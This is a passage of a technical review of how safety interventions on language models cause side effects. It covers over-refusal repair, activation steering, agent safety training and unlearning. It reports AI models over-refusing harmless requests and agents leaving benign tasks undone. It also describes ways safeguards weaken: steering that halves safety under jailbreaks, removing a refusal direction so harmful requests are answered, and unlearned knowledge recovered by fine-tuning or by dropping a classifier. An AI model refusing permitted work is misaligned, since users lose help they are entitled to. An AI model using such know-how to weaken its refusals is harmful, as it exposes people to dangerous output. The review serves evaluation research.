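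Developers can also repair a finished chat model. GOAL, a method from Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trains on harmful requests, ordinary requests and harmless lookalikes together. Each example produces a gradient g, which determines how training changes the weights. For the lookalikes, GOAL replaces it with

g′ = g − Pg,

where Pg is the part of g that lies along the ten main directions of the gradients from harmful requests. This keeps lessons about the lookalikes separate from lessons about refusing. GOAL also trains the model to keep the two kinds of request apart in its activations.

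On Llama 2 7B Chat, GOAL raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 26% to 77% on the hard part of OR-Bench and from 76% to 97% on OKTest, while safety on JailbreakBench stayed at 96%. Most of the gain came from the training data, since ordinary fine-tuning on data that included harmless prompts resembling harmful ones reached 66% and 92%. None of the four capability scores fell by more than 0.7 points, but all four tests were multiple choice, and the damage RepBend did to written answers did not show up on tests of that kind.

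### Steering a model away from over-refusal

Activation steering can reduce over-refusal without training, but its side effects may appear only under jailbreak attacks. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes efficacy (whether steering changes the target behaviour) from specificity (whether it leaves everything else unchanged). It divides specificity into general abilities, closely related behaviour, and that related behaviour under unusual conditions. When the target is over-refusal, the last two are refusing harmful requests and refusing them under jailbreaks.

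The study tested five steering methods on four chat models. The table gives percentages before and after steering with the simplest method, which uses the difference between average activations. The examples used to compute the steering vector included refusals of harmful requests, to help the models keep refusing such requests.

| Model | Harmless requests answered (OR-Bench) | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with jailbreaks | MMLU |
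|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 → 58 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 | 55 → 48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52 → 86 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 | 62 → 59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 → 95 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 | 49 → 50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35 → 54 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 | 29 → 29 |

Steering made all four models more willing to answer harmless requests and mostly preserved their refusals of plainly harmful ones. But under jailbreaks, it halved Llama 3.1 8B's safety score and lowered the other three models' scores by 15 or 16 points. Goyal and Daumé offer a good explanation. They found that harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak lay close to harmless requests in one model's activations. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore has much the same effect on these harmful ones.

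Steering a model towards more refusals can also make it refuse more harmless requests. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), it raised Llama 2 7B Chat's average safety from 50% to 80%, but also raised over-refusal on OR-Bench from 60% to 76%. Selective edits to the model's components did better, with 88% safety and 66% over-refusal. *Steering Externalities* (ICML 2026) reports that steering for harmless goals that don't involve refusals can weaken a model's refusals.

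### Testing consistency before and after

Nobody seems to have published a repeated test like Larsen's on a model before and after an intervention. Lu and colleagues come closest. They tracked the total probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to a list of refusal phrases during safety training. For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the total reached about 10% early in training. A test at temperature 0 could easily miss such a change, because the most likely reply may still be an answer. The 10% only roughly indicates the chance of a refusal, since the list includes phrases such as "No," that can also begin an ordinary answer.

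The test needs repeated samples of each request. Suppose a model always answers 90 of 100 harmless requests and always refuses the other 10. After an intervention, it refuses every request one time in ten. The refusal rate is still 10%, but the stability index has fallen from 1 to 0.9 on every request. A single run of each version would show about 18 changed decisions, but a model that now consistently refuses a different set of requests could produce the same result.

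The stability index would be misleading on its own, however. A model that always complies with a harmful request has an index of 1. If safety training makes it refuse nine times out of ten, the index falls to 0.9 even though the model has become much safer. Researchers would therefore need to report the index with separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

Tests of refusal consistency would also need to measure how much the original model's answers vary between runs. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, did this with questions about social bias that the model should decline to answer. Between two runs of the same small model with different seeds, up to 27% of correct refusals became stereotyped answers. Rath subtracts this baseline from the change seen after training. A test of refusal consistency could do the same, and could repeat the training with several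 seeds to measure how much the results depend on the seed.

The choice of judge matters most for harmful requests. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for harmful compliance. Having the judge score identical replies several times, as Larsen's data allowed, would show how much of the apparent inconsistency comes from the judge. The labels also have to suit the intervention. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares refusal training with training that focuses on whether the answer itself is safe, and the second kind may be meant to produce careful partial answers.

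The prompts should include rewordings as well as exact repeats. According to *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), evaluations rarely check whether a model accepts one wording of a harmless request and rejects another. XSTest alone may also be too narrow, since *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation with over-refusal on newly generated questions, while OR-Bench scores had a strong positive one.

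Such a test would be practical for small models. Collecting 30 replies to each of XSTest's 450 prompts, both before and after an intervention, would produce 27,000 replies, well under half the number Larsen collected.

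## Safety training and tool use by agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, reading what they return and deciding what to do next. An agent usually refuses by not calling a tool, so the over-refusal seen in conversation could lead agents to leave harmless tasks undone. Two teams looked for this side effect using the same safety training data and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

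### The original test

*AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models often refuse to explain a crime but will carry it out if they have tools. GPT-4o mini, for example, refused about 90% or more of the harmful questions in AdvBench but only 18% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a test for agents.

Zhang and colleagues built a data set of 18,749 examples. They wrote 240 short chains of actions, such as searching the web, editing files and publishing a post, and had a language model turn the chains into both harmful and harmless requests. That chain could become a request to republish stolen articles or to publish a reading list. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals for the harmful requests. For the harmless ones, Mistral Large carried out the task with simulated tools, and the data set includes every call. The researchers also added 4,010 ordinary tool-use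 examples from two public collections.

The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of them, Functionary, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had already tuned for tool use. The AgentHarm benchmark pairs 176 harmful tasks with 176 harmless ones, and the claim about helpfulness is based on the harmless tasks. The table gives percentages before and after training.

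| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Average score on harmless tasks | Harmless tasks with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0 → 79.5 | 0.0 → 2.8 | 69.1 → 63.3 | 35.8 → 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6 → 85.8 | 0.0 → 5.7 | 53.4 → 64.2 | 16.5 → 36.4 |
| Functionary | 52.8 → 88.6 | 0.6 → 12.5 | 45.9 → 53.5 | 21.0 → 27.3 |

Two of the models got better at harmless tasks and the third lost six points. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "minimally impacting or even positively enhancing" helpfulness. That is a fair summary of the scores, although Functionary afterwards refused one harmless task in eight. The harmless examples were essential, since without them Qwen2.5's score on harmless tasks fell to about 35%.

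### The re-test

Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, found that agents are most likely to carry out a harmful request at the start of a session. They recommend warming the agent up with a few ordinary tasks first. In an appendix, they compare this warm-up with fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the AgentAlign data. They also created their own safety test, SODA.

| Test | Before | After |
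|---|---|---|
| SODA, safe | 44.1% | 91.4% |
| AgentHarm, safe | 60.8% | 100.0% |
| BFCL multi-turn, correct | 64.0% | 17.0% |
| API-Bank, correct | 85.6% | 64.8% |

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) includes multi-turn tasks in which an agent works through several steps in a simulated environment. A program then compares the environment's final state with the correct one. API-Bank has 48 working tools for tasks such as scheduling and banking, and its scoring program compares the agent's calls and their parameters with a reference answer.

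Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist appointment to Thursday and invite her sister. The agent replies that it has done both, but it has created a second appointment and left the first in place. A judge who reads only the reply may well accept it, while a check of the calendar finds two appointments. The calendar check also accepts any sequence of tool calls that leaves the calendar correct, whereas matching the calls against a reference sequence can reject a valid alternative. The calendar check doesn't assess what the agent tells the user, so it complements a review of the reply.

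Sun and colleagues argue that the original evaluation missed the damage because AgentHarm's harmless tasks are easier and less realistic. This is only partly convincing, because most of AgentHarm's criteria check for specific calls with the right parameters, and a judge model handles only matters such as whether a piece of text is plausible. AgentHarm's partial credit may matter more. An agent that gets three of four steps right can still earn a good AgentHarm score, but it fails a BFCL task if the last step leaves the environment in the wrong state. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data contains no conversations in which the user adds requests along the way.

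Sun and colleagues write that the retrained model "largely stops making tool calls", but they report no count, and the API-Bank result suggests otherwise. A model that makes no calls can't match a reference call, and this one still scored 65%. (The printed API-Bank percentages fit 284 scored items rather than the 207 tasks in the paper's description, so the score probably counts individual calls.)

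Moderate damage to individual tool calls could explain the collapse on BFCL. If a task needs four correct calls and each is right 85.6% of the time, independently of the others, the agent completes 54% of tasks. At 64.8% per call, it completes 18%. This is only a rough illustration, because real tasks vary in length and the two benchmarks use different tools.

### Whether the two results conflict

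The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 47-point fall on BFCL, measured on 200 tasks, has a margin of error of about 8 points. The untrained model scored between 64% and 67% in four runs, while the retrained model scored between 14% and 18.5% with different numbers of warm-up tasks. The 21-point fall on API-Bank also has a margin of about 8 points. But these figures come from a single training run, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

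Qwen3-4B was not one of the three original models, and it was probably already much better at this kind of task. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 7B scored 16.5% on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, so it could not have lost 47 points. Imitating Mistral Large's tool calls may help a weak model but harm a stronger one by replacing better ways of calling tools. The original results loosely fit this explanation, since the two models with the lowest starting scores improved and the one with the highest got worse, but this is a sample of only three models.

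The training also differed, with Zhang and colleagues using LoRA or a compressed variant of it and Sun and colleagues retraining all the weights. Full training may harm tool use more than LoRA does, as Zhu and colleagues found it did with calibration. Both teams trained for about one pass over the data, except that Ministral's training had a limit of 800 steps. Zhang and colleagues warn that longer training leads to over-refusal. The learning rate matters at least as much, but Sun and colleagues don't give theirs. Their model got a perfect safety score on AgentHarm, where the original models refused 80% to 89% of harmful tasks. This may be a sign of heavier training, although the two teams measured safety differently.

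The re-test therefore shows that this data can badly damage a capable agent, but it doesn't show that the original models were damaged in the same way. Running AgentHarm's harmless tasks on the retrained Qwen3-4B would have helped explain why the results differed. A steep fall in its score would suggest the model or the training as the cause, while a steady score would suggest the choice of benchmark.

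The refusals may not be the cause either. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained an earlier version of Qwen3-4B on about 700 multi-turn tool-use examples with no safety data. Its multi-turn BFCL score fell from 22.7% to 15.9%, while its single-turn scores held steady or rose slightly. They used reinforcement learning, so the comparison with AgentAlign is loose, but it suggests that training Qwen3-4B on only the harmless part of the AgentAlign data would be a useful control.

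Liu and colleagues also found that multi-turn scores depend heavily on the test setup. More detailed instructions in the system prompt raised the same model's score from 22.9% to 37.5%, and reformatting the conversation history changed scores by six to eight points. These effects are much smaller than 47 points, but if the setup changes between the two measurements, they could hide an ordinary side effect or be mistaken for one.

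### Other safety training for agents

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in their own results but gave it little attention. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, they trained two models to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. Some versions also learned to distrust malicious tool outputs. "BFCL Live" consists of requests contributed by real users.

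| Model | Safety training | BFCL | BFCL Live | Team's own test of harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 95.3 | 75.2 | 56.0 |
| 7B | Malicious users | 84.3 | 54.7 | 97.0 |
| 7B | Malicious users and tools | 91.3 | 54.7 | 92.5 |
| 14B | None | 95.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| 14B | Malicious users | 68.5 | 32.2 | 92.5 |
| 14B | Malicious users and tools | 67.3 | 42.2 | 94.6 |

Sha and colleagues write in their abstract that the training preserves "strong utility on benign tasks". They cite the 7-billion-parameter model's drop from 95.3 to 91.3 as evidence that BFCL scores barely fell. They don't discuss the larger model, which lost 28 points on BFCL and 33 on BFCL Live after the same training.

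The reward Sha and colleagues used is a likely explanation. On a harmless request, the model earned the reward for making at least one well-formed call without asking for confirmation, even if it called the wrong tool. Such training teaches a model to act, which probably helped on the team's own test, but not to choose its calls carefully. The trained models may also have asked for confirmation during BFCL tasks, which BFCL would count as a failure. Sha and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

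*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) examines BFCL prompts that small agents no longer got right after they were trained to take account of what their tools do. An agent had asked a question instead of making a call in only 5 of 122 cases, so excess caution explains very little of the loss. The training data also contained no requests that matched a tool's topic but not its function, and the agents became more likely to call an unsuitable tool for such requests.

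Several tests found no loss:

- *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that a model kept its BFCL performance while complying with more than 80% fewer harmful function-calling requests. The training included ordinary function calls that the model had to keep handling as before. AgentAlign's data also included ordinary tool use, so that precaution is evidently not enough by itself.
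- *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports higher task success after safety training in all five categories of AgentDojo, a test of agents under attack. In banking tasks, success rose from 9% to 34%. The untrained agent succeeded at no more than 16% of tasks in any category, so it had little to lose.
- The warm-up that Sun and colleagues recommend hardly changed tool use. Across seven models, 20 ordinary tasks raised the average BFCL score by 0.1 points and the API-Bank score by 0.6. Filling the conversation with examples of refusals instead lowered them by 4.3 and 2.4 points, and cost Llama 3.1 8B about 20 points on API-Bank.

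Whether a paper finds a loss on BFCL can depend on which tasks it runs. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for making agents safer, uses BFCL as a capability check but runs only single-turn categories. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, single-turn scores held up while multi-turn performance fell by almost a third.

### Steering an agent's tool calls

There is much less evidence on activation steering. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations on a few requests for each tool to get one vector per tool. Adding the difference between two of these vectors made eight models name the target tool in 56% to 78% of single-turn tests. The target tool usually didn't suit the request, so these tests measure control over the model rather than the quality of its work.

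In the multi-turn experiment, a program changed the model's tool choices instead of adding a vector. Before each call, it found the tool vector closest to the model's current activations and, if that vector belonged to a different tool from the one the model had chosen, usually switched to that tool. Across five models, task success changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points on 20 airline tasks, each run once. No single model's change was statistically significant. In total, the models completed 45 of 100 tasks without the replacement and 33 with it. The replacement may therefore have reduced success, but the 100 results are not independent because all five models ran the same 20 tasks.

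The models' own choices on BFCL were more accurate than the program's, so some harm would be unsurprising. The result is therefore very weak evidence about steering. Wu and colleagues note that adding a vector while an agent works through a task "remains untested" in their study.

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tested steering vectors in 50 short agent scenarios, but counted tool calls rather than completed tasks. Without steering, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B made no tool calls in 38% of scenarios. A vector meant to increase tool use raised that share to 58% at strength 2 but lowered it to 26% at strength 3, where 88% of the calls were web searches. The rise to 58% is a difference of ten scenarios in one of 35 steered conditions, so it could be chance.

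A vector for autonomy had clearer effects. At strength 2, the model asked the user for help about a tenth as often, and nearly half of its calls executed code, up from none. At strength 5, it made no calls in any scenario. A developer who tested only strength 2 would see a more active agent, but Yap's counts don't show whether it finished more of its tasks or just checked with the user less often.

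## Unlearning and the knowledge it was meant to spare

Most of the interventions described so far damage abilities by accident, but unlearning is supposed to remove some knowledge deliberately and leave the rest intact. A developer might want a model to forget how to make a virus more transmissible but still explain how vaccines work, although the two subjects share many facts. The knowledge to keep is represented in training by a retain set, which is text on which the model has to behave as before. The usual check is to test the model on material like the retain set and on MMLU.

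The training protects performance on the retain set, so good results there don't show whether the model kept its other knowledge. MMLU is much broader, but its score is usually reported as an average over 57 subjects, so a drop of 30 percentage points in one subject of average size would lower the overall score by only about half a point.

### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security. To avoid publishing the most dangerous information, it covers knowledge that leads up to that information, lies close to it or forms part of it. An early version had 4,157 questions and came with an unlearning method called CUT. The published version has 3,668 questions and a related method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning).

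RMU trains a model to lower

‖h_f − c·u‖² + α·‖h_r − h_r⁰‖²,

where h_f and h_r are one layer's activations on the forget and retain text, h_r⁰ are the original model's activations on the retain text, u is a fixed random vector, and c and α are constants. The first term replaces the activations on dangerous text with something close to noise, which later layers can't use to find the answer. The second term holds the activations on other text, usually Wikipedia articles, where they were.

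The original check consisted of MMLU and MT-Bench. The model card *Zephyr RMU* gives these scores for Zephyr 7B. Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests.

| Model | WMDP, biology | WMDP, cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

The Center for AI Safety's project page, *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes MMLU accuracy after CUT as "nearly untouched". The one-point loss after RMU would fit that description too, but an average can't show whether the loss was spread evenly or concentrated in a subject such as virology. Li and colleagues warn that removing knowledge of computer attacks may harm defenders as much as attackers, and they suggest giving approved users the original model.

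The check has changed little since then. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP, MMLU and a Wikipedia retain set, though it focuses on MMLU topics close to biological and computer security, where damage is most likely.

### Damage near and far from the target

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how damage changes with distance from the forgotten material. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects by meaning and built ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately and tested every resulting model on the forget set, other passages on the same subject, and passages on the nine other subjects.

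Their main measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. They divided the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before, so a ratio of 2 means the model is choosing between about twice as many tokens. For one combination of model and method, Llama 3.1 8B with gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forget set badly. The table shows the results for this combination.

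| Text | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The model lost about nine points on the material it was supposed to forget and about three on unrelated subjects. It could still answer more than half the questions about the forget set, so unlearning removed too little knowledge to justify the losses elsewhere. Accuracy fell by similar amounts on the same subject and on other subjects, so perplexity gives better evidence that the damage is smaller on material less related to the forget set. Average perplexity was highest on the forget set and lowest on other subjects for both models and all three methods in the study.

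Gradient ascent is also the harshest of the three methods, because it has no term to protect the retain set. Perplexity on the forget set rose by only 5% to 65% with the other two, NPO and UNDIAL, but almost thirteenfold with gradient ascent on Qwen2.5 7B. NPO and UNDIAL may therefore do less damage partly because the models forgot less. Su and colleagues did not test RMU.

The paper also reports that damage depends on which passages the model forgets, varying 2.15-fold across the 100 forget sets for Llama with gradient ascent. That figure is doubtful because the paper also gives 2.15 as the ratio between average damage on the forget set and on other subjects.

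### Predicting the damage

If the choice of forget set matters, a developer would like to know the damage before running the training. Su and colleagues tried to predict the ratio

ρ = ln(R_e) / ln(R_f),

where R_f is the perplexity ratio on the forget set and R_e is the ratio on some other set of passages. A value of 0 means that the other passages are unharmed, and 1 means that they suffer as much as the target. The averages in the table above give about 0.78 for the same subject and 0.52 for other subjects.

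Su and colleagues trained three types of predictor and tested each on subjects it had not seen. The predictors used 80 features of the two sets of text, such as length, variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning. The most useful feature was the distance in meaning between the two sets. The best predictor explained 82% to 87% of the variation in damage in five of the six combinations of model and method, and 53% in the sixth, NPO on Qwen. On a tenth subject, kept out of the whole process, the best predictor explained 58% to 89%.

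Those last figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three predictors, chosen after the results were known. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the predictor that had done best on the first nine subjects explained only 50% of the variation on the tenth, and another explained 26%.

The paper's evidence on how well the predictor ranks forget sets is also inconsistent. A developer choosing among several forget sets mostly needs to know which would do the most damage. For UNDIAL, the paper reports rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of 0.86 to 0.90 across both models, but a separate comparison, apparently using the same procedure, gives 0.59 for Llama. It is therefore unclear whether the predictor is a good guide or only a rough one.

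Each predictor also had to be trained on 90 completed unlearning runs on the same model with the same method. The approach is therefore better suited to a company that handles many deletion requests than to a team that wants to remove a single dangerous subject.

### Where MMLU held and where it collapsed

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, tested 14 unlearning methods on Llama models of three sizes and ran MMLU after each. The models had been trained on facts about the invented authors in TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, and then had to forget a tenth of them. In 41 of the 42 cases, the MMLU score stayed within two points of the original. The exception was RSNPO, a variant of NPO, which lowered the score by 11.7 points on the 8-billion-parameter model but by less than two on each of the smaller ones.

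MMLU scores were similar for unlearning methods that differed greatly in what else they preserved. The TOFU benchmark has its own utility score, the harmonic mean of nine measures of what the model should have kept, so the score drops to almost zero if any one measure does. On the smallest model, SimNPO had a utility score of 0.59, NPO 0.30 and PDU 0.00, while their MMLU scores were 47.9%, 47.7% and 46.3%.

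Yin and colleagues were mainly interested in whether forgetting lasts. Fine-tuning on 20 of the forgotten examples brought back much of the rest, whichever method they had used. They attribute this partly to methods that stop pushing once the correct answer has become unlikely. Their remedy, margin calibration, adds a short training stage that works on the margin

m = ln p(correct token) − ln p(most likely other token).

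The extra stage pushes m down towards its level in a model that never saw the forgotten material, and the push does not weaken just because the correct token has become rare. A second term keeps the model's replies to ordinary instructions close to those of the model that never saw the material. The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent for seven of the methods, before and after this stage.

| Method | 1B (originally 48.0) | 3B (originally 61.6) | 8B (originally 67.0) |
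|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 47.6 → 46.6 | 61.5 → 61.5 | 66.6 → 64.6 |
| NPO | 47.7 → 44.2 | 61.8 → 61.6 | 66.7 → 65.4 |
| RMU | 46.8 → 26.8 | 59.7 → 60.1 | 65.8 → 64.3 |
| SAMNPO | 47.5 → 25.6 | 61.7 → 58.0 | 66.6 → 65.7 |
| CRNPO | 48.0 → 28.7 | 61.6 → 56.4 | 67.1 → 56.9 |
| RSNPO | 46.6 → 40.2 | 60.9 → 59.7 | 55.3 → 50.1 |
| JensUn | 47.9 → 44.5 | 61.4 → 42.8 | 66.9 → 23.5 |

Margin calibration made forgetting more durable in every comparison, but it lowered the scores of three of the smallest models almost to chance. At 8 billion parameters, 11 of the 14 models lost no more than three points. JensUn shows the opposite pattern, with a modest loss on the smallest model and a score below chance on the largest.

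Yin and colleagues call the loss of utility "benchmark-local rather than general capability", meaning it mostly affects TOFU scores. That description is fair for most methods on the larger models, and they name the exceptions. On the smallest model, the average TOFU utility score fell from 0.27 to 0.11.

### Reasoning about forgotten and unforgotten subjects

Models that reason in writing before they answer can reveal an unlearned fact in their reasoning even if their final answer omits it. R²MU, a method from 2025, therefore extends RMU to this reasoning. It pushes the activations on reasoning steps about the unlearned material towards random vectors, and uses mathematics problems to preserve general reasoning ability.

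In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) applied R²MU to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned about invented authors. On prompts about the authors it was supposed to forget, the model's reasoning collapsed in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the size of the forget set. In a published example, the model repeats fragments such as "to become" and never finishes its reasoning, so it gives no answer. No forgotten facts leaked into the answers, but mostly because there was no legible text that could contain them.

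Older methods collapsed less often than the paper's percentages might suggest. For gradient ascent on the smallest forget set, the reported collapse rate of 47% covers only the replies that leaked nothing. The rate across all replies is about 18%.

Collapse on these prompts is a bad way to forget, since "I don't know" would serve a user better, but it isn't evidence of damage to knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Maccoby and Wang tested that knowledge with questions about other invented authors, real authors and general facts. The model's combined score on these questions fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585. The score compares the wording and meaning of answers with reference texts, so the drop indicates substantial damage but doesn't show whether the model's reasoning got worse.

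Their own method, REDaCT, scored between 0.771 and 0.786 on the same questions. It does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks the reasoning sentence by sentence, cuts it off at the first leak and inserts a learned vector that steers the model toward refusing. The classifier raised no false alarms on the retained authors, so the model's replies to those questions did not change. But the forgotten facts are still in the weights, and anyone who can run the model without the classifier can extract them.

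Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, directly evaluated the reasoning of models that take both images and text. They used a judge model to check whether each chain of reasoning was valid and supported by the evidence in the prompt. Every unlearning method that changed the weights made reasoning worse, including on material the models were supposed to keep. R²MU did severe damage, and models trained with it often repeated words such as "wait".

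The final answers showed almost none of this damage. After R²MU, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B fell only from 54.1% to 52.8% on retained profiles of people, and from 60.7% to 57.0% on the profiles it was supposed to forget. In this experiment, then, the model's reasoning suffered although it had forgotten very little. Only one language model judged the reasoning, and Li, Yao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the repeated words are hard to explain by bias in the judge.

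That rival method steers activations while the model runs, and it needs its own safeguards for the knowledge it is meant to spare. When the researchers removed the parts that control when it steers and that protect the directions used for reasoning, accuracy on the retained profiles fell from 54.1% to 34.0%.

### Behaviour that changes along with the knowledge

Unlearning can also change behaviour unrelated to the forgotten facts. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed RMU so that it no longer pushes activations towards a random vector. They assumed that a model represents some concepts, such as truthfulness, as directions in its activations. To find a direction w, they trained a simple classifier to tell apart the activations on two sets of prompts, such as questions with true and false answers.

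They then unlearned the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material in two ways. The first adds the concept by training the model to move its activations on the forget text from their original value h⁰ to h⁰ + c·w. The second removes the concept by training them toward h⁰ − c·(h⁰·w)·w, which subtracts the part of h⁰ that lies along w. Both keep the activations on Wikipedia text steady. The table shows selected results in percent, with a random vector in place of w as a control.

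| Change, model and measure | Original | With concept | With random vector | MMLU with concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth added, Zephyr 7B: TruthfulQA, one right option | 39.0 | 44.9 | 38.4 | 58.4 → 54.9 |
| Truth removed, Zephyr 7B: same test | 39.0 | 26.1 | 38.6 | 58.4 → 52.0 |
| Positive sentiment added, Zephyr 7B: negative reviews labelled positive | 13.3 | 44.9 | 16.8 | 58.4 → 54.8 |
| Refusal added, Llama 3 8B: harmless requests refused | 3.8 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 63.8 → 62.5 |
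| Refusal removed, Llama 3 8B: harmful requests refused | 98.1 | 1.9 | 98.1 | 63.8 → 55.1 |
| "Name the capital" added, Zephyr 7B: capitals named without instructions | 24.6 | 69.0 | 11.2 | 58.4 → 54.8 |
| Worked examples added, Qwen2.5 7B: GSM8K without examples | 10.1 | 47.2 | 6.8 | 71.8 → 58.7 |

Some of these changes are improvements. Adding the truth direction raised TruthfulQA scores, and adding the direction for worked examples helped Qwen solve more problems without examples, although the original model solved 82% when given real ones. The refusal results are more alarming. Adding the refusal direction made Llama 3 8B refuse every harmless request in the test but lowered its MMLU score by little more than one point, so someone running only MMLU, the usual check, would have seen almost nothing wrong.

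The training pushes activations towards the concept only on texts about biology and computer security. The effect probably spreads because the same weights also process film reviews and everyday requests, and a retain set of Wikipedia articles contains few examples of either.

A random vector usually has less effect because it is nearly at right angles to any particular concept. Dang and colleagues prove that the overlap between a random unit vector in d dimensions and a fixed one is at most ε with a probability of at least

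1 − 2·exp(−(d − 1)·ε²/2).

With 4,096 dimensions, a common number for models of this size, the overlap stays below 0.05 at least 98.8% of the time.

A random vector that misses a concept can still do damage. After unlearning with one, Mistral 7B answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93% of positive film reviews, which the original model had never done. Its MMLU score also fell by eight points. This result is the closest to ordinary RMU, which also uses a random vector.

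The claim that each concept affects only its own task is also too strong. Dang and colleagues write that the direction for capitals left unrelated tasks "unaffected", but Zephyr's score for naming opposites fell from 6.1% to zero. The direction for naming the language a person speaks cut Zephyr's score for capitals from 24.6% to 0.7%. These scores started low because the prompts did not state the task, so a user who asks a full question might not notice the drops.

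Dang and colleagues caused most of these shifts on purpose, but a developer could cause one by accident. According to their paper, a recent variant of RMU called ReVa already uses a refusal vector as its target, to make the model more honest. Testing ReVa on harmless requests would show whether it also makes models refuse too often.

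## Activation steering measured on many behaviours at once

Tests of single abilities have shown that steering can harm retrieval from long inputs, weaken refusals and change how agents call tools. Several teams have since measured many behaviours in the same experiment, and mostly found side effects that a steady MMLU score would not have revealed.

### A dispute about persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. In *Persona vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on data that gave them bad traits, and used the vectors to counter those traits in two ways. In inference-time steering, they subtracted the vector whenever the fine-tuned model ran. In preventative steering, they added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait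 during training, there is less pressure on the weights to change in that direction.

The researchers reported that preventative steering did little or no harm to the model's capabilities, as measured by its MMLU score. One reader objected to this claim, saying that a steering coefficient of 1.0 cut the "evil" trait from about 90% to 50% but also cut MMLU from about 58% to 50%. The reader did not say which method these figures came from. They fit inference-time steering better, since the researchers wrote that this method made the model "less intelligent". If the figures do come from inference-time steering, both sides were right about different methods.

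Later results support this reading. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering on three models at coefficients up to 3. For any given trait and model, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the coefficient increased. The experiments steered sycophancy and hallucination, not evil, and changed only one layer, so they are not an exact check of the reader's figures.

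Steering can lower a model's accuracy on newly taught facts without lowering its MMLU score. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5 7B 1,000 facts from after its training data ended. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93%, but the model also made up more answers to other questions. With enough inference-time steering to remove this side effect, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. With preventative steering, it was 79%, and MMLU stayed level. Chen and Arditi call the side effects of preventative steering minor, but a 14-point loss on the facts the training was meant to teach seems larger than that.

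Preventative steering can also raise scores on ability tests. In the persona vectors paper, a model trained on correct medical advice with the "evil" vector added scored 72.3% on MMLU, compared with 68.8% after the same training without the vector and 72.4% before this training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on FoQA, a question-answering test, rose from 42.5% to 48.9% as the steering coefficient increased from 1 to 5. The vector may have kept the model from overfitting.

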